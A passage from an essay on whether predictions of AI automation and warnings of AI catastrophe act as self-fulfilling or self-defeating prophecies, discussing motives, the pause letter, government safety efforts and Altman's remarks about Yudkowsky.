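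The critics have motives too. Drago runs a company that would profit if people invested in augmentation, and boyd notes that gloomy certainty appeals to funders and makes for good opinion pieces. People who fear for their jobs have an obvious reason to hope that automation is avoidable. Having a motive does not make either side wrong.

A person's motive for making a claim can be a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Readers can look up when Hall and Héroult made aluminium without trusting Mechanize. Motives matter more when the evidence is private. If the head of a laboratory cites an unreleased model as proof that rapid progress is certain, outsiders have to rely on the word of someone who gains if they believe it.

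### A true prediction can be a bad excuse

Suppose full automation comes because enough people believed it was inevitable and acted accordingly. They would have been right that it would come, but wrong that it would come whatever people chose, because they could have chosen differently if they had believed something else. Someone who starts a false rumour about a bank cannot defend himself by pointing out that the bank failed. Similarly, the more people help to bring about full automation by calling it inevitable, the less they can use its inevitability as an excuse.

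If calling automation inevitable has no effect, the founders may be right that it was coming anyway, though engineers who help to build it would still be taking part. If automation turns out well, people who hastened it by predicting it can take some credit.

People who warn about AI face the same test. Merton noted that a prophecy can also keep itself from coming true by changing how people behave, and Roussel and colleagues think that warnings about AI have begun to do this. In 2023 researchers called for a six-month pause and then declared that AI might cause human extinction. Later that year 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks, and by May 2024 a group of governments had agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes. If such efforts prevent a disaster, the warnings may later look exaggerated. So far the evidence that the warnings have changed behavior is mixed,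 because laboratories ignored the call for a pause, and governments might have acted simply because ChatGPT had impressed them.

Warning of a danger can also help to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent much of his life warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, yet Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up its development. According to Altman, he had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has his own reasons to say this, but it is plausible that people who heard how powerful the technology could be wanted to build it themselves. A critic who calls disaster certain may also persuade others that trying to prevent it is pointless. Saying that disaster will follow unless governments act gives them a reason to act, and the prediction isn't false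 if they succeed.

Drago openly hopes for a self-fulfilling prophecy of his own. He argues that a culture that believes in a future for people will build one, and he wants writers, investors and engineers to spread that belief. Such a belief could attract money and talent to augmentation, as a shared target did for chips. But customers or voters would still have to think that what augmentation offered was worth paying for.
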